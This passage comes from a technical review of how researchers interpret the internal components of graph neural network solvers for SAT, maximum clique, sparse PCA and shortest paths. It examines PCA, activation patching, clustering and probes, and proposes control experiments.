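Part of the improvement from LPR may also reflect a weak baseline. Min and colleagues reported scores of 1.000 on IMDB, 0.999 on COLLAB and 0.952 on Twitter, using their three input features and a checked form of top-k selection. Shoham and colleagues' top-k selection scores 0.90, 0.77 and 0.76 on these datasets, and LPR brings the scores back to about the earlier level. Differences in training data and test graphs could contribute to the gap between the two top-k results, as could the ten starting vertices that Min and colleagues' decoder tried on Twitter.

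Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The average LPR on COLLAB is given as 1, with a standard deviation of 0.26. Scores can't exceed 1, so a deviation that large requires an average of about 0.93 or lower. On Facebook, 26 percent of clique members fall in the lowest quarter of PC1 scores, compared with 24 percent of other vertices. This is hard to reconcile with a ranking by degree, because each member of a clique of 30 has at least 29 neighbors. PC1 may have pointed the other way in some of the ten Facebook graphs, which would put the vertices with the highest degrees in the lowest quarter.

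Shoham and colleagues link weak correlations with degree to poor results from top-k selection, since the correlations and the results are both lowest for Twitter and Facebook. The other datasets don't support this link. YouTube and COLLAB have the same correlation of 0.92, but top-k selection scores 0.99 on one and 0.77 on the other. On medium planted graphs, the correlation is perfect, but top-k selection scores 0.55.

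### Whether learned rankings improve on degree

*Unsupervised Ordering for Maximum Clique* (Min and Gomes, 2025) compares a learned vertex ranking directly with degree. Min and Gomes trained a scattering network to order the vertices for an exact search algorithm, which always finds the largest clique but takes longer with a poor order. On random graphs with 200 vertices and 90 percent of all possible edges, the search took 14.4 million steps with a random order, 12.5 million when sorted by degree and 12.1 million with the learned order. Degree provided most of the benefit, and the network reduced the number of steps by another 3.4 percent. At other densities, the further reduction was between 1 and 5 percent. Degree was one of the network's two inputs, so this information was available to it from the start.

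*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) studies the maximum independent set problem, which is to find the largest set of vertices with no edges between them. This is the maximum-clique problem with edges and non-edges exchanged, so low-degree vertices are the useful ones. One learned solver, LTFT, builds its solution one vertex at a time. On most of the denser random graphs, it chose a vertex with the lowest remaining degree in over 85 percent of its steps. On graphs with 1,000 vertices and an average degree of 100, it found sets of 60.9 vertices on average. A simple program that always picks a vertex of lowest degree found 60.6, and the classical solver ReduMIS found 66.6.

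Wu and colleagues also examined how the better solvers differ from this simple program. They arranged the vertices of each finished solution in the order that came closest to picking the lowest degree every time. The best solvers departed from that rule mainly in the first third of the sequence. The same analysis of the scattering network's cliques could show whether the network ever makes an early choice that differs from one based on degree.

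The scattering network can use more than degree if it receives more information. When Sharman and Hassini (2025) added more vertex features to its input in *ARM-Explainer*, the median size of the cliques it found on a set of large benchmark graphs rose from 29.5 to 36. Its reliance on degree in Shoham and colleagues' study may therefore be due as much to the lack of other information as to the limits of the architecture.

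### From cliques to sparse PCA

Shoham and colleagues also applied the trained network to sparse PCA, here as a problem to solve instead of a way to read embeddings. The task is to find a small group of variables that share a hidden signal. They generated data with 1,000 variables and 1,000 observations, from a distribution with the covariance matrix

Σ = I + vvᵀ,

where v has k nonzero entries, each 1/√k or −1/√k with a random sign. Any two variables in the group have a covariance of 1/k or −1/k. Random error in a measured covariance is about 0.03, so a larger group is harder to find, whereas a larger clique is easier.

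The network treats the covariance matrix as a graph's adjacency matrix. Shoham and colleagues compared it with covariance thresholding, the leading method for instances of medium difficulty. This method sets small covariances to zero, computes the first eigenvector of the resulting matrix and selects the k variables with the largest entries. The network was trained only on planted cliques, but with LPR it did about as well as covariance thresholding for group sizes up to 50, while top-k selection deteriorated quickly. The comparison favored covariance thresholding, since they tried 80 thresholds on each dataset and reported the best result.

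Shoham and colleagues conclude that the network learned a universal principle of ranking by row sum, which equals degree for an adjacency matrix. They observed the same pattern when they trained on sparse PCA and tested on cliques, though they give no figures. But the diffusion step divides each entry of any matrix it receives by a column total, then sums across each row. If an untrained network already ranks vertices by degree, this arithmetic is enough to explain the transfer to covariances.

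Ordinary row sums can't be the whole explanation, however. In the matrix Σ, the row for variable i adds up to

1 + v_i Σ_j v_j.

If half of the group's signs are positive and half negative, the entries of v add up to zero and every row sums to 1. The row sums would then not reveal the group, even with unlimited data. Taking absolute values avoids this problem, because the group's rows then sum to 2 and all other rows to 1, whatever the signs. It would also keep the column totals in the diffusion step away from zero. The paper doesn't mention taking absolute values, so it is unclear exactly which quantity PC1 follows on these data.

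Shoham and colleagues present the network with LPR as the first combinatorial method to match covariance thresholding, which relies on eigenvectors. If the network ranks variables by row sum, a much simpler method should do equally well: repeatedly delete the variable with the smallest sum of absolute covariances until k remain. They don't report this test. Equal performance would strengthen their claim about a new algorithm, but it would also mean that the algorithm doesn't need the network.

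## Shortest-path networks: comparing components with a known algorithm

Researchers did not specify the procedures that NeuroSAT and the clique networks learned, so they have to guess which quantities the networks' components might track. For shortest paths, they can train a GNN to imitate a particular algorithm step by step. The algorithm's intermediate values show what the network should represent at each step.

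### Bellman–Ford and training on its steps

The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a source node to every other node. It starts with a distance of 0 at the source and infinity everywhere else. In each step, every node v updates its distance to

d_v ← min( d_v, min (d_u + w(u,v)) ),

where the inner minimum runs over the neighbors u of v, and w(u,v) is the length of the edge between them. The node also records its predecessor, the neighbor through which its shortest known path arrives. Suppose S is the source and the edges are S–A with length 0.2, S–B with 0.9, A–B with 0.3 and B–C with 0.4.

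| Step | S | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 (from S) | 0.9 (from S) | ∞ |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 (from S) | 0.5 (from A) | 1.3 (from B) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 (from S) | 0.5 (from A) | 0.9 (from B) |

A fourth step changes nothing, so the algorithm stops. C has the right predecessor after step 2 but the right distance only after step 3.

A round of message passing has the same form, because each node combines what it receives from its neighbors. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) trained GNNs to predict the distances and predecessors after every step. They trained on graphs with 20 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 100. On the 100-node graphs, their best network predicted the right final predecessor for 89 percent of nodes, compared with 79 percent for a network trained on predecessors alone. Most of the gain came from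 also learning to predict whether each node is reachable from the source, since the figure was 81 percent without that task.

This training forces the embeddings to contain the distances, because a linear layer has to read them out after each step. Finding distances in the components would therefore be less surprising than finding support in NeuroSAT. *Algorithmic Concept-Based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) goes further: it builds a layer of concepts into the network's output stage and extracts logical rules from that layer.

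### Components of whole graphs

*Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (Mirjanić, Pascanu and Veličković, 2023) is an early attempt to describe the embeddings of such a network. The paper simplifies an existing GNN until its only nonlinear operation is taking the maximum over messages. This is enough for Bellman–Ford, because the minimum it needs is a maximum with the signs reversed. The simplified network's embeddings have 128 entries.

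The points in their plots are whole graphs instead of nodes. For each graph and step, they took the largest value of each entry over all nodes, which leaves one vector of 128 numbers. They selected graphs on which the algorithm takes the same number of steps, T, and applied PCA in two ways:

- In the step-wise analysis, every graph at every step is a separate row, so a graph appears as a path of T points.
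- In the trajectory-wise analysis, a graph's vectors from all steps form one row of 128·T numbers, so its whole run is a single point.

On random graphs, the first three components explain 96.4 percent of the variance step-wise and 63.5 percent trajectory-wise. Combining the nodes by their mean instead of their maximum raises the trajectory-wise figure to 94 percent.

The step-wise analysis subtracts a single mean for all steps, so it includes any movement that all the graphs share. The averaged matrices for NeuroSAT leave this movement out. Mirjanić and colleagues found that movement between steps outweighs the differences between graphs. Bellman–Ford itself would produce such movement. In the example above, the number of nodes with a finite distance goes from 1 to 3 to 4 and then stays at 4, so the embeddings of a network that marks these nodes would move a lot at first and then slow down.

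The plots show this pattern, with large movements in the first few steps and little change from the fifth. Mirjanić and colleagues describe it as convergence to an attractor, a set of states that draws in nearby states. But the network's final state is less stable than the algorithm's. Running the network for more steps than the algorithm needs lowers its accuracy, whereas extra steps of Bellman–Ford would leave the finished distances unchanged.

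Mirjanić and colleagues changed the input graphs in ways that have a known effect on the algorithm and looked at how the embeddings moved, rather than comparing the components with the distances directly. When they multiplied all of a graph's edge lengths by the same number, which they varied between 1/2 and 1, the graph's embeddings formed a curve. Almost any network would give this result, because only one number varies.

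Their other change gives each node a number h and replaces w(u,v) by w(u,v) + h(u) − h(v). In the example, if h is 0 for S, 0.1 for A and 0.2 for B, the direct path from S to B shrinks from 0.9 to 0.7 and the path through A from 0.5 to 0.3. Every path from S to B changes by the same amount, because the h values of the nodes in between cancel. The algorithm therefore makes the same choices at every step.

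Mirjanić and colleagues made many such versions of each of eight random graphs, and the versions of each graph formed a separate cluster. They conclude that the network groups graphs on which the algorithm runs identically. However, the versions of a graph also have the same edges and fairly similar edge lengths, so the network could group them by their inputs alone. A control would change the lengths by similar amounts, but in ways that alter the predecessors.

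### Changing the embeddings along a direction

Mirjanić and colleagues also changed the embeddings during a run and measured the effect on accuracy, which the SAT, coloring and clique studies did not do. They collected the main direction of variance from each of hundreds of clusters of reweighted graphs. For each test graph, they used the direction of the closest cluster and, as a control, the mean of all directions.

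| Change to the embeddings | Closest cluster's direction | Mean direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 93.6% |
| Noise along the direction | 88.6% | 90.6% |
| Direction removed | 63.5% | 5.2% |
| Only the direction kept | 71.7% | 26.1% |

Noise along a random direction left accuracy at 93.2 percent. This is a weak baseline, since a random direction among 128 dimensions lies almost entirely outside the few that the embeddings occupy. The loss from noise along the cluster's direction is also within the reported standard deviations.

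Removal has a much larger effect, so the network probably relies on what these directions contain. But removing the mean direction does far more damage than removing the one that fits the graph best. We would expect the opposite if the damage measured how much information a direction contains about a particular run. The mean direction may contain a large part of the embedding that is common to all graphs. The paper also does not report the accuracy after removing a random direction.

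### Two failures and their proposed repairs

To diagnose the network's errors, Mirjanić and colleagues compared its predictions with the algorithm's, without using the components. Nearly all the nodes with a wrong final predecessor had the right one at an earlier step, whereas Bellman–Ford always ends with the right predecessor. An early match doesn't prove that the network had found the shortest path, since C in the example has the right predecessor before it has the right distance.

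The errors typically occurred when two paths had similar lengths. In a ten-node example, the network switched three nodes to wrong predecessors in the last step, and the competing distances differed by only 0.04 to 0.09. Mirjanić and colleagues suspect that taking the maximum of the messages causes these errors, because training then adjusts only the largest message. They replaced the maximum with a weighted sum in which each message m has a weight proportional to exp(m/0.01). If two messages are −0.50 and −0.52, their weights are 88 and 12 percent, so training can adjust both. A message of −0.90 would have practically no weight.

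The network was also less accurate when distances were long. Halving the probability of an edge lowered accuracy from 93 to 87 percent, and shortening the edges restored it. The reported rise in average distance, from 0.15 to 1.1, is odd because halving the number of edges in a dense random graph should only about double the average distance. The paper's fix, which it calls decay, was to multiply the embeddings by 0.9 after each step.

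They tested both changes on a stronger network, Triplet-GMPNN, using CLRS-30, a benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms.

| Version | Tasks on which it is best | Tasks on which it beats the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 11 | – |
| Weighted sum | 8 | 15 |
| Decay | 2 | 10 |
| Both | 9 | 11 |

One of the three changed versions is best on 19 of the 30 tasks, which Mirjanić and colleagues report as an improvement on the majority of tasks. If all four versions were equally good, a changed one would be best on 22 or 23 tasks by chance. No single changed version beats the original on more than half of the tasks. On Bellman–Ford, accuracy rises from 98.7 percent to 98.8 percent with the weighted sum and 99.0 percent with both changes.

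There was little for decay to improve here, since Triplet-GMPNN already handles long distances well. The weighted sum seems to have helped the simplified network more, raising its accuracy on the sparser graphs from 87 to 96.5 percent.

*The Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoner* (2024) cites the attractor as a reason to solve directly for a state that the update leaves unchanged. Its successor, *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024), reports competitive results for a network that isn't told how many steps to take. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a GNN working on binary numbers can learn to execute Bellman–Ford exactly, on graphs whose size depends on the number of bits.

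### Activation patching and its approximation

*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) looks for the connections inside a GNN that carry out the computation. Its method builds on activation patching, which takes one activation (the value of one unit) from a run on a corrupted input, copies it into a run on the original input and recomputes everything after it. The change in the output is the activation's effect. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying in this direction shows what breaks the behavior, while copying in the opposite direction shows what restores it.

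Exact patching needs a separate run for every activation or connection tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each activation's change by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes.

Suppose two units hold the lengths of two paths, and the output is the smaller length. On the original input, the units hold 0.5 and 0.9, so the output is 0.5.

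| Unit | Original | Corrupted | Output after patching | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |

At the original values, the output changes with unit 1 at a slope of 1 and does not change with unit 2. The estimate for unit 1 is too large because unit 2 takes over at 0.9. The estimate for unit 2 misses its effect completely.

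Such errors matter in practice. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak match between estimated and true effects (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the true effects. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) reduce the error in language models by adding a term based on second derivatives. This would not help in the example, where the second derivatives are zero on both sides of the switch. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) proposes patching a few components exactly and using the results to correct the other estimates.

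He and colleagues mainly use a version that averages the slopes at 20 points between the corrupted and original inputs. If both units in the example change steadily together, unit 1 is smaller for the first 40 percent of the way and unit 2 is smaller for the rest, so their scores are 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.6 × (−0.5) = −0.3. Neither score equals the effect of patching that unit alone, but the method no longer misses unit 2, and the two scores add up to −0.1, the total change in the output.

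In a GNN, each connection has a separate score at every node of the graph. MINAR averages these scores over nodes and graphs before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects at different nodes can cancel. To build a circuit, it takes the connection with the highest score, adds the highest-scoring path from input to output that contains it, and repeats this with the next connection.

### A circuit of ten connections

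He and colleagues first applied MINAR to a network from *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (Nerem, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The network has two layers for two steps of Bellman–Ford and takes the minimum over messages. Training uses a few small graphs and only the distances after the second step. It also penalizes the size of the weights, which pushes unnecessary ones towards zero.

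Nerem and colleagues proved that if such a network comes close enough to the minimum of a similar loss, which counts the nonzero weights, it must carry out Bellman–Ford on graphs of any size with only a small error. One step needs five nonzero weights, two to add a neighbor's distance to the length of the edge and three to pass on the result, so two steps need ten.

MINAR found a circuit of ten connections among 18,240. On test graphs with up to 200 nodes, the circuit alone had an error of 0.0545, slightly below the full network's 0.0578. Without the circuit, the network's error was 21,871. The circuit's accuracy on its own is the stronger result, because the error measure divides by the network's output and becomes very large when that output is close to zero, so the size of the second error means little.

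Ranking the connections by the size of their weights gave the same ten as the patching scores, so the scores weren't needed to find this circuit. The training penalty had already isolated those connections, though this took longer than learning the task. The network was accurate on large graphs after about 1,000 passes through the training data, but the circuit still had 73 connections then and didn't shrink to ten until about 3,000 passes.

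He and colleagues trained a second network to predict reachability as well. Its circuit had 11 connections and was almost identical to the first. The network computes reachability as

2.65 − 0.29 × (its internal value for the distance),

and classifies a node as reachable if the result is high enough. It gets every test node right, so accuracy could not have revealed this shortcut. We would expect it to fail on reachable nodes with long enough edges.

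A third network learned seven graph algorithms, with 99,712 connections in the part that all seven share. It was less accurate, scoring 83 percent on Bellman–Ford for larger graphs. Its circuits for Bellman–Ford, Dijkstra's algorithm and Prim's algorithm overlap strongly, which He and colleagues interpret as the network reusing components for related tasks. But these are also the three tasks whose corrupted inputs had all edge lengths set to zero. Their circuits may overlap because all three respond to edge lengths, even if the network processes the lengths differently for each task. The overlap between the circuits for depth-first search and two tasks that build on it is better evidence of reuse, because their corrupted inputs differ.

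### What each method can establish

In the network with the ten-connection circuit, the first layer passes a single number per node to the second. If the other entries of the embedding stay constant, PC1 would explain all the variance and order the nodes by their distance after one step, so PCA would lead to the same reading as the circuit. The high explained variance would still be weak evidence that the distances are accurate. He and colleagues give every node except the source a starting value of 1,000, so most of the variance would come from the gap between nodes that the algorithm has reached and those it hasn't.

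In the network that also predicts reachability, the same component would separate reachable from unreachable nodes. The circuit shows that the network derives reachability from the distance, but researchers looking for a reachability concept would find one in this component and could conclude that the network computes it separately.

A circuit is this easy to read only when training has made the network very sparse, and the third network isn't very sparse. MINAR's results also depend on how researchers corrupt the input. PCA needs no corrupted inputs and can describe the state of a dense network, but it doesn't show which operations produced that state or use it next.

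Combining the methods would give a precise test. In the example, a two-step network should give B a distance of 0.5. Suppose researchers find a component that follows distance and, after the first layer, shift A's embedding along it by the equivalent of 0.1 in distance. If the network uses that component as Bellman–Ford would, B's final distance should rise to 0.6, while A's should stay at 0.2 because of its direct edge to S. If they shift A's embedding by the equivalent of 0.5 instead, B's distance should rise only to 0.9, because the direct edge from S is then shorter than the path through A.

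## What large variance can and cannot show

Researchers have interpreted the leading components of four kinds of solver. For each, the table lists how much variance the components explain, what they track, the strongest test of the interpretation and an important missing control.

| Network | Explained variance | What the components follow | Strongest test | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
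| NeuroSAT | PC1 90%, PC2 8% | Truth value, support, appearance count | The signs on PC1 often give an assignment that satisfies the formula | Changing PC1 during a run |
| GNN-GCP (3-coloring) | Not reported | Color class, support | A triangle in all 100 successes and none of the 100 failures | Comparing vertices of equal degree |
| Scattering network (maximum clique) | PC1 over 95% | Degree | PC1 ranks vertices as the output scores do on planted graphs | An untrained network |
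| Simplified Bellman–Ford network | First three 96.4% | Progress through the algorithm | Removing a direction lowers accuracy from 93.6 to 63.5% | Removing a random direction |

In the three cases with a reported figure, a few directions hold nearly all the variation, but the figures measure different things. NeuroSAT's 98 percent is the share of variation between literals within a round. The Bellman–Ford figure is for whole graphs and includes the movement they share from step to step. The concepts also differ, since degree is fixed while truth values and support depend on the state.

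The first three readings come from one research group. Elad Shoham, Havana Rika and Dan Vilenchik co-wrote the papers on NeuroSAT, coloring and cliques. All three papers compare leading components with quantities from classical algorithms, so a weakness in that approach would affect all of them. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent groups would be. Only the reading of truth values has outside support. Hůla and colleagues found separate regions for true and false literals in a similar network.

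### High variance without any use

Suppose a network's state is (10a, b), where a and b are independent, each with variance 1, and the next layer outputs b. The covariance matrix is diagonal, with entries 100 and 1, so PC1 is the first axis and explains about 99 percent of the variance. Deleting PC1 leaves (0, b) and doesn't change the output for any input, but deleting PC2, which explains only about 1 percent, makes the output 0 for every input.

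We can also reverse the two components without changing what the network computes. If the network stores 100b instead of b and the next layer multiplies by 1/100, the output is still b. But the state is now (10a, 100b), so PC1 follows b and explains 99 percent. In general, if R is any invertible matrix and W holds the next layer's weights, then

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh.

A network with state Rh and weights WR⁻¹ gives the same answers as the original, although its principal components can be entirely different.

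Training can increase the variance of useful quantities. A penalty on large weights favors storing a useful quantity at a large scale, because the network can then read it with a small weight. Random noise in the embeddings has the same effect, since a larger signal is easier to recover. But these pressures don't reliably shrink a quantity that the network never uses, especially if message passing produces it as a by-product.

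In a network that repeats its update, a direction with little variance can also decide the outcome later. Suppose two literals differ by 0.01 along some direction early in a run and the difference grows by 20 percent per round. After 30 rounds it is about 2.4, which is within the range of distances from zero that Shoham and colleagues give for variables with a support of 1 in dense formulas. The direction that started this growth would contribute almost nothing to the average variance.

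### Simple features and unfamiliar inputs

In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested how a feature's share of the variance relates to its role in the computation. They trained networks to compute several features of the same input, on tasks where the features played matching roles. Simpler features and features learned earlier accounted for more of the variance in the networks' representations, even when the networks had learned all the features equally well.

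This matters for solvers because the candidate concepts differ greatly in complexity. A GNN can compute degree or appearance count in one round, whereas backbone membership depends on every satisfying assignment. If the same bias holds for GNNs, a component that follows a simple count could have a large variance just because the count is simple, and a more complex quantity could be in the 2 percent of the variance that NeuroSAT's first two components leave out. However, NeuroSAT's largest component follows truth values, which are much harder to compute than appearance counts, so a bias toward simple features can't by itself explain why that component is the largest.

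In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as predicting balanced brackets, then simplified the networks' internal states by clustering them or keeping only their leading directions. The simplified versions matched the original networks closely on inputs like those in training, but less closely on inputs with systematically new structure. On some of these new inputs only the original network gave the right answer, and on others only the simplified version did.

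For example, let the state be (a, b) and the output a + b. In training, a has a variance of 1 and b has a variance of 0.01, so keeping only PC1 loses 1 percent of the output's variance. If b has a variance of 1 on new inputs, keeping only that component loses half of the output's variance.

For NeuroSAT, Shoham and colleagues computed separate components for sparse, dense and planted formulas, so success on one dataset doesn't guarantee that the network uses the same direction on another. One could test this directly by using PC1 from the sparse formulas to read assignments and support in the dense ones. If it worked as well as the dense formulas' own PC1, the network would be using the same direction for both.

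### Why repeated summing favors one direction

Message passing can concentrate variance in one direction without any training. Take the graph with edges A–B, B–C, B–D and C–D again, and give each node two numbers. The first is 1 for A and 0 for the others, and the second is 1 for C and 0 for the others. In each round, every node adds its neighbors' numbers to its own.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Variance explained by PC1 |
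|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 67% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 79% |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 3) | (1, 3) | (1, 3) | 85% |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (6, 10) | (4, 9) | (4, 9) | 91% |
| 4 | (10, 14) | (18, 32) | (14, 28) | (14, 28) | 98% |
| 5 | (28, 46) | (56, 102) | (46, 88) | (46, 88) | 99.7% |

By round 5, PC1 explains nearly all the variance and ranks the nodes B first, then C and D tied, then A. This ranking matches their order by degree, even though the rule has no learned weights and no task to solve.

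The matrix I + A, where A records which nodes are adjacent, describes one round. Its eigenvectors are patterns of values over the nodes, and each round multiplies every pattern by its eigenvalue. The eigenvalues here are 3.17, 1.31, 0 and −0.48. Each round therefore multiplies the size of the second pattern relative to the first by 1.31/3.17, or 0.41. After many rounds, all the nodes' vectors are nearly multiples of one vector, so the table of embeddings is close to a rank-1 matrix.

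Adding weights to this linear rule changes less than one might expect. If H(t) is the table of embeddings after t rounds, with one row per node, then

H(t) = (I + A)ᵗ H(0) W₁W₂…W_t.

The weights W₁ to W_t mix the entries of each embedding in the same way for every node. They can change PC1's direction in the latent space, but they don't normally restore faded patterns across the nodes. *Rank Collapse Causes Over-Smoothing and Over-Correlation in Graph Neural Networks* (Roth and Liebig, 2023) shows that, as layers are added, a small subspace comes to dominate the embeddings, and that this subspace depends on how the network combines neighbors and not on the learned transformations.

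If each node averages its neighborhood instead of summing it, the leading pattern is the same value at every node, so all the nodes of a connected graph become alike, which is called over-smoothing. PCA subtracts the common value and describes the remaining differences, so PC1 can explain 99 percent of the variance even when the total variance is close to zero. A report of explained variance should therefore also give the total variance, preferably for each round.

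These results apply most directly to linear updates. NeuroSAT has nonlinear functions, a memory, and a separate message from each literal's negation, all of which can preserve differences between nodes. Rank collapse might help explain why one direction holds 90 percent of the variance in NeuroSAT's embeddings, but not why the signs along that direction satisfy thousands of clauses at once. For the clique network, the earlier derivation from a constant input already explains why the first component dominates after a single layer.

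### Clusters, single neurons and probes

Other methods for finding concepts in GNNs don't rank directions by variance. The state (10a, b) with output b is a convenient example for comparing them with PCA.

| Method | Result in the example |
|---|---|
| PCA | PC1 follows a |
| K-means with two clusters | The clusters separate low from high a |
| Single entries and their output weights | Only b has a weight |
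| Linear probe | Both a and b are perfectly readable |
| Deletion | Only deleting b changes the output |

*GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) treats each cluster of embeddings as a concept. One of its test graphs has 700 nodes, 400 of which belong to 80 five-node "houses". A GNN has to classify every node as the top, middle or bottom of a house or as part of the surrounding graph. Magister and colleagues grouped the node embeddings into ten clusters and trained a decision tree to predict a node's class from its cluster alone. They call this tree's accuracy "completeness".

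They also listed eight kinds of position within a house that good clusters should distinguish, such as a bottom node on the side away from the rest of the graph. The table gives the best result over the network's layers for k-means on the original embeddings and on three reduced versions. t-SNE and UMAP are nonlinear methods designed to keep nearby points close together.

| Embeddings | Positions found, out of 8 | Completeness |
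|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.964 |
| Reduced by PCA | 4 | 0.949 |
| Reduced by t-SNE | 6 | 0.810 |
| Reduced by UMAP | 6 | 0.934 |

Magister and colleagues recommend using the original embeddings to avoid losing information. The best scores for the original and PCA-reduced embeddings are very close. With a fifth of the nodes set aside for testing, the difference is about two nodes. In the final convolutional layer, however, PCA lowers completeness from 0.964 to 0.869. On two other artificial graphs, the best scores are 1.000 for both versions on one and 0.949 against 0.938 on the other.

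The results for Reddit discussions are too uncertain to count against PCA, although the scores are much lower with it. Across the convolutional layers, completeness ranges from 0.924 to 0.969 with the original embeddings and from 0.286 to 0.571 after PCA. The low scores match fractions with small denominators, such as 2/7 and 4/7, which suggests that they come from only a handful of cases.

Clustering the original embeddings has the same problem with variance. K-means minimizes squared distances, so a direction with little variance hardly affects the clusters even if it is kept. Completeness also doesn't measure what the network uses, because the decision tree predicts the correct class rather than the network's answer. It can therefore reach 0.964 when the network's own accuracy is 0.956.

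In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) instead study single entries of the embedding, which they call neurons. For each neuron, they search for a combination of simple conditions that describes the nodes where it is active. In a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, they found neurons for carbon rings and for NO₂ groups, both of which chemists associate with mutagenicity.

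When the output layer is linear, researchers can calculate how much each neuron adds to each answer. This shows the neuron's effect, which the concept it responds to may not reveal. In a network that predicts whether a film is an action film or a romance, one neuron is active at nodes with at most seven neighbors and another at nodes with at most five. The first is a strong indicator of action and the second of romance, though their concepts alone would suggest similar effects.

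Xuanyuan and colleagues also found that some neurons with a clear concept contributed little to any prediction, so a network does not necessarily depend on a concept that is easy to describe. In two of their tasks, the most important neurons had only middling interpretability scores, around 0.5. Longer training made neurons harder to interpret, sometimes without improving accuracy. The networks for mutagenicity had the same test accuracy after 100 and 400 passes through the data, but their neurons were much more interpretable after 100.

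Deleting single neurons was a poor test of importance because several neurons often carry the same information. The mutagenicity network had at least three neurons for NO₂ groups. Principal components have an advantage because one direction can combine several neurons. If three entries of an embedding all hold the same value b, deleting one leaves two copies, but removing the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 removes all three.

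*Do Graph Neural Network States Contain Graph Properties?* (Pelletreau-Duris, van Bakel and Cochez, 2024) uses linear probes, which predict a chosen property from the embeddings by regression. It measures their success by R², the share of the property's variance that the probe predicts. Ordinary regression can give a small entry a large weight, so a probe can find b in the example as easily as a, but this doesn't show which of the two the network uses.

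In their most controlled task, each graph contains a small grid, a house, or both, and the network must recognize the graphs with both. A grid contains four squares and a house contains one, so only graphs with both have five. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) classified every test graph correctly. The GIN pools its node embeddings into one vector, and a probe on the first dense layer after pooling predicted the number of squares with an R² of 0.93.

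The label is correlated with the number of squares, so some of this success is automatic. If the classes are equally large and half the negative graphs contain a grid, a layer that held only the correct label would give an R² of 0.58. The higher value means that the layer also separates graphs with a grid from graphs with a house, which the correct answer doesn't require because both have the same label.

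In the next layer, the R² for squares is still 0.88, while the R² for triangles falls from 0.89 to 0.11. Triangles aren't needed for the answer, so the drop fits the idea that the network gradually discards irrelevant properties. This contrast is more informative than either high score alone, because it shows that the network treats the two properties differently even though they were almost equally readable in the previous layer.

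Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues go further and argue that a property is useful for the task if a probe can predict it, but their results on 1,491 drug compounds include a counterexample. In the first layers, the probe predicts the number of atoms with an R² of 1.00. Before probing, they join the embeddings of all the atoms into one vector and fill the unused places with zeros, so the amount of padding reveals the number of atoms, whatever the network has learned. After pooling, when there is no padding, R² drops to 0.41. The networks labeled "control" are also trained, but without regularization, so they can't show what an untrained network would contain.

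### Tests that would settle the question for a solver

Shoham and colleagues cite work on image classification in which a concept counts as important if removing it makes the results worse. They don't apply this standard to NeuroSAT. Applying it, along with a few controls, would separate what message passing produces automatically, what training adds and what the solver relies on.

The easiest control is an untrained network. Researchers could give NeuroSAT perhaps 20 different sets of random weights and, for each set, run it on the same formulas, compute new components and repeat every comparison. The majority vote could easily reappear after the first round, since the update rule gives literals with equal counts equal embeddings, but satisfying assignments for dense formulas should not reappear. Support is harder to predict, because the signs on PC1 define an assignment even in an untrained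 network, and each variable has a support under that assignment. If the distances from zero tracked support as closely as in the trained network, the match would not be evidence of learning.

Training also changes the size of the weights, so a second control should train the network on the same formulas with randomly assigned labels. Selsam and colleagues found a related result in their second network, which grouped literals by the contradictions in its training formulas. Ordinary hardware is enough, since Shoham and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal computer with a single graphics card.

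To compare rival quantities, one has to hold one of them fixed. If x is the confidence of a vertex in the coloring network, y its support and z its degree, the partial correlation of x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)),

where each r is an ordinary correlation. Suppose that confidence and support have a correlation of 0.84, and so do support and degree. If the correlation between confidence and degree is 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.77, so support explains much that degree doesn't. If it is 0.9, the partial correlation falls to 0.36. The same reported match can therefore be strong or weak evidence for support, depending on a number that the coloring study doesn't give.

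The formula assumes linear relationships. NeuroSAT's Boolean formulas have enough variables for the more direct comparison suggested earlier, between variables that occur equally often. Within one round of one run, that comparison could also show whether the PC1 distance follows support or support minus the make count.

To test whether NeuroSAT uses PC1, researchers could delete it in every round. If a is the unit vector for PC1 and m is the mean embedding in that round, they would replace each literal's embedding h by

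h − a·aᵀ(h − m).

Deleting PC1 from the embeddings sets all the PC1 scores to zero, where undecided variables normally lie. NeuroSAT's LSTM vectors need similar treatment, because the network might otherwise use them to restore the deleted scores.

Shoham and colleagues read the assignment from PC1, so deleting PC1 removes their answer even if the solver never uses that direction. One solution is to delete PC1 until round 100, then stop deleting it and count how many more rounds the network needs to find a satisfying assignment. If it needs as many as a fresh run, the deletion has erased all its progress. If it recovers within a few rounds, the information must also exist elsewhere.

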